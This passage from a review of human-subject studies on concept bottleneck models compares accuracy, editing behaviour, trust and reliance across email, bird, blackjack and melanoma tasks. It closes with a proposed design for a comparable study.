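Everyone classified ten items and received no feedback. The model was right on eight of them and wrong on two.

| Participants' accuracy | No support | Label only | Fixed concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
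| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Birds, model right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

In the email study, all three kinds of support helped, and the differences between them were not significant. In the bird study, both groups with concepts did significantly better than the group without support, while the label-only group did not. But neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group, which is the comparison that matters for judging the concepts. Copying the model's answer every time would have given a score of 80%, only 2 or 3 points below the groups with concepts.

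Concepts might be most useful when the model is wrong. On the emails that the model misclassified, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those with only the label. This result is encouraging but uncertain, because the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047) and the group with editable concepts, who saw the same information as the fixed-concept group, did not differ significantly from the label-only group. The bird study also did not replicate the finding. Its averages imply that people with fixed concepts were right on only about half of the photographs that the model misclassified, no better than with the label alone.

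The effect of the concepts is harder to judge because only the groups with concepts read a list of the six features, with definitions and the class that each one predicts. The bird version of the list also showed where on the bird to look. Everyone in the bird study saw three example photographs of each species. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the list, which was a short lesson in telling sparrows apart that a printed page could provide without any model.

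Bogani and colleagues also renamed concepts on the bird interface to make them easier to understand. The encoder was trained on CUB's labels for the colour of the nape and the crown, but participants saw these outputs as "warm-coloured eyebrow" and "crested head". A participant could therefore judge a concept wrong by its displayed name even when the encoder was right by its training label, so the study may understate how much well-named concepts would help.

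### Who edits the concepts

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (36% with emails and 35% with birds). The rest mostly edited in the right places. Across the whole group, people changed 33% of the wrong bird concepts and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, where it is less clear whether a concept such as "operational tone" is present, the figures were 22% and 9%.

Accuracy on the bird task was 88% when people had edited at least one concept and 79% when they had not. On the email task, editing made no significant difference. After Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who never edited, accuracy with editable bird concepts rose to 86%, significantly higher than in the label-only group.

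That comparison favours the concepts, because it removes the least engaged people from one group but not the other. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion did not produce a comparable gain with emails, so engagement alone is unlikely to explain the result. Engagement could still explain part of the result, since effort may help more on an unfamiliar task.

People also edit concepts to find out how the model works. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people used a CBM that read playing cards and recommended moves in blackjack. Some could adjust each concept with a slider. They made 243 changes, and about two thirds looked like experiments, such as moving a slider part of the way or moving it more than once. An engineer who collects edits as new training labels should therefore ask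 users to confirm which edits are corrections.

In the blackjack study, seeing the concepts raised players' accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Making changes had no significant further effect, but with only 13 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

### Studies with clinicians

Few tests have involved doctors. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, but only eight used written explanations based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

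Furby and colleagues also tested a skin-disease CBM with 12 clinicians, who each diagnosed ten images. Seven of them edited concepts, but only 14 of their 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis. The edits mostly improved the accuracy of the concept values but not of the model's diagnoses. Simulated interventions can hide this problem because they keep correcting concepts until the output improves, whereas the clinicians changed only two or three concepts per image.

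The model was right on 70% of these images. Clinicians agreed with its original diagnosis on 81.8% of the images where they edited nothing and on 65.6% of those where they edited something. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing helped clinicians match their trust to the model's accuracy. But people probably edit most when they already doubt the diagnosis, which would produce the same difference.

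Chanda and colleagues' 2024 study was much larger, with 116 clinicians. Their model detects named characteristics of a lesion and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The clinicians worked first without help, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation that named the characteristics and marked them on the image. Their balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnosis, and to 73.2% when the explanation was added. Almost all of the gain came from the diagnosis alone, and the further increase with the explanation was not statistically significant.

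A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a benefit. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with the model's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). But the dermatologists always saw the explanations second, on images they had already reviewed, so a second look could account for some of the gain. The newer model also has an extra output layer, trained partly on images without concept labels, so its diagnosis may not depend only on the characteristics it displays.

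### Trust and reliance

Explanations can increase trust without improving decisions. In the 2024 melanoma study, they raised clinicians' trust in the model by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%, but their accuracy barely changed. Clinicians also agreed with the model more often. When the model was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, although this increase was not statistically significant.

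Bogani and colleagues found no significant difference in overall trust between the three groups with model support. People who had edited concepts gave lower ratings on one of eight questions, which asked whether the system could outperform a novice. Their lower ratings may be a reasonable response to seeing the model's mistakes.

Visible mistakes can also make people reject a correct answer. In the bird study, people seemed less likely to follow a correct label when more of the concepts beside it were wrong, but only when they could not edit the concepts. The evidence is weak because no photograph had more than two wrong concepts. The trends with and without editing differed significantly, but neither was significant by itself.

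A designer should therefore measure reliance by what people do. Over-reliance means accepting the model's wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting its correct ones. If the model is wrong on a share $e$ of the images, people's overall accuracy is

$$A = (1-e)\,A_{\text{right}} + e\,A_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ are their accuracies when the model is right and when it is wrong. In the email study, fixed concepts raised $A_{\text{wrong}}$ by 13 points, which adds only $0.2 \times 13 = 2.6$ points to overall accuracy. With a model that errs on 5% of images, the same improvement would add 0.65 points. That could still be worthwhile if the errors are missed cancers.

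### A study a designer could run

Suppose a designer has a bird interface with ten concepts. She can first ask about 20 people to mark each concept in a set of photographs as present, absent or "cannot tell", without showing them any model output. She then rewrites or drops any concept that people often get wrong. The same people can then try to predict the model's output from the concept values.

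For the main study, she randomly assigns new participants to the four levels of support that Bogani and colleagues used. She can answer a different question by comparing each pair of neighbouring levels.

| Comparison | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|
| Label only and no support | Knowing the model's answer |
| Fixed concepts and label only | Seeing the concepts |
| Editable concepts and fixed concepts | Being able to change them |

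If she can run only two groups, she should compare fixed concepts with the label alone. Every group should get the same guide to the species and their features, so that only the display differs. Each person should see only one version of the interface, which avoids the second-look problem in the melanoma studies.

Showing each person twenty photographs, with the model wrong on four, would keep the error rate at 20%. Some of the errors should come from a wrong concept, which a careful reader can catch. If the model also gives wrong answers when all its concepts are right, the test should include some of those errors too, because plausible concepts might persuade people to accept a wrong answer. A few of the 16 correct answers should come with a wrong concept, to test for under-reliance, where people reject answers they should accept.

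The main outcomes are $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$, reported separately. Time per image, confidence and trust are useful additions. The analysis should include everyone assigned to a group, even those who never clicked on a concept, because some real users won't click on one either.

Bogani and colleagues calculated that they needed 85 people per group. If each person sees two model errors, each group gives 170 answers for estimating $A_{\text{wrong}}$, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 10 percentage points. With four errors per person, the margin would be about 7 points. Both margins are slightly too small, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. A study of this size can detect a large effect on over-reliance but could easily miss one of 3 or 4 points.

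With a larger budget, she could add a group that sees concept values taken from a different photograph with the same model output. If those values help as much as the real ones, people are benefiting from seeing an explanation rather than from what the encoder found in the image.
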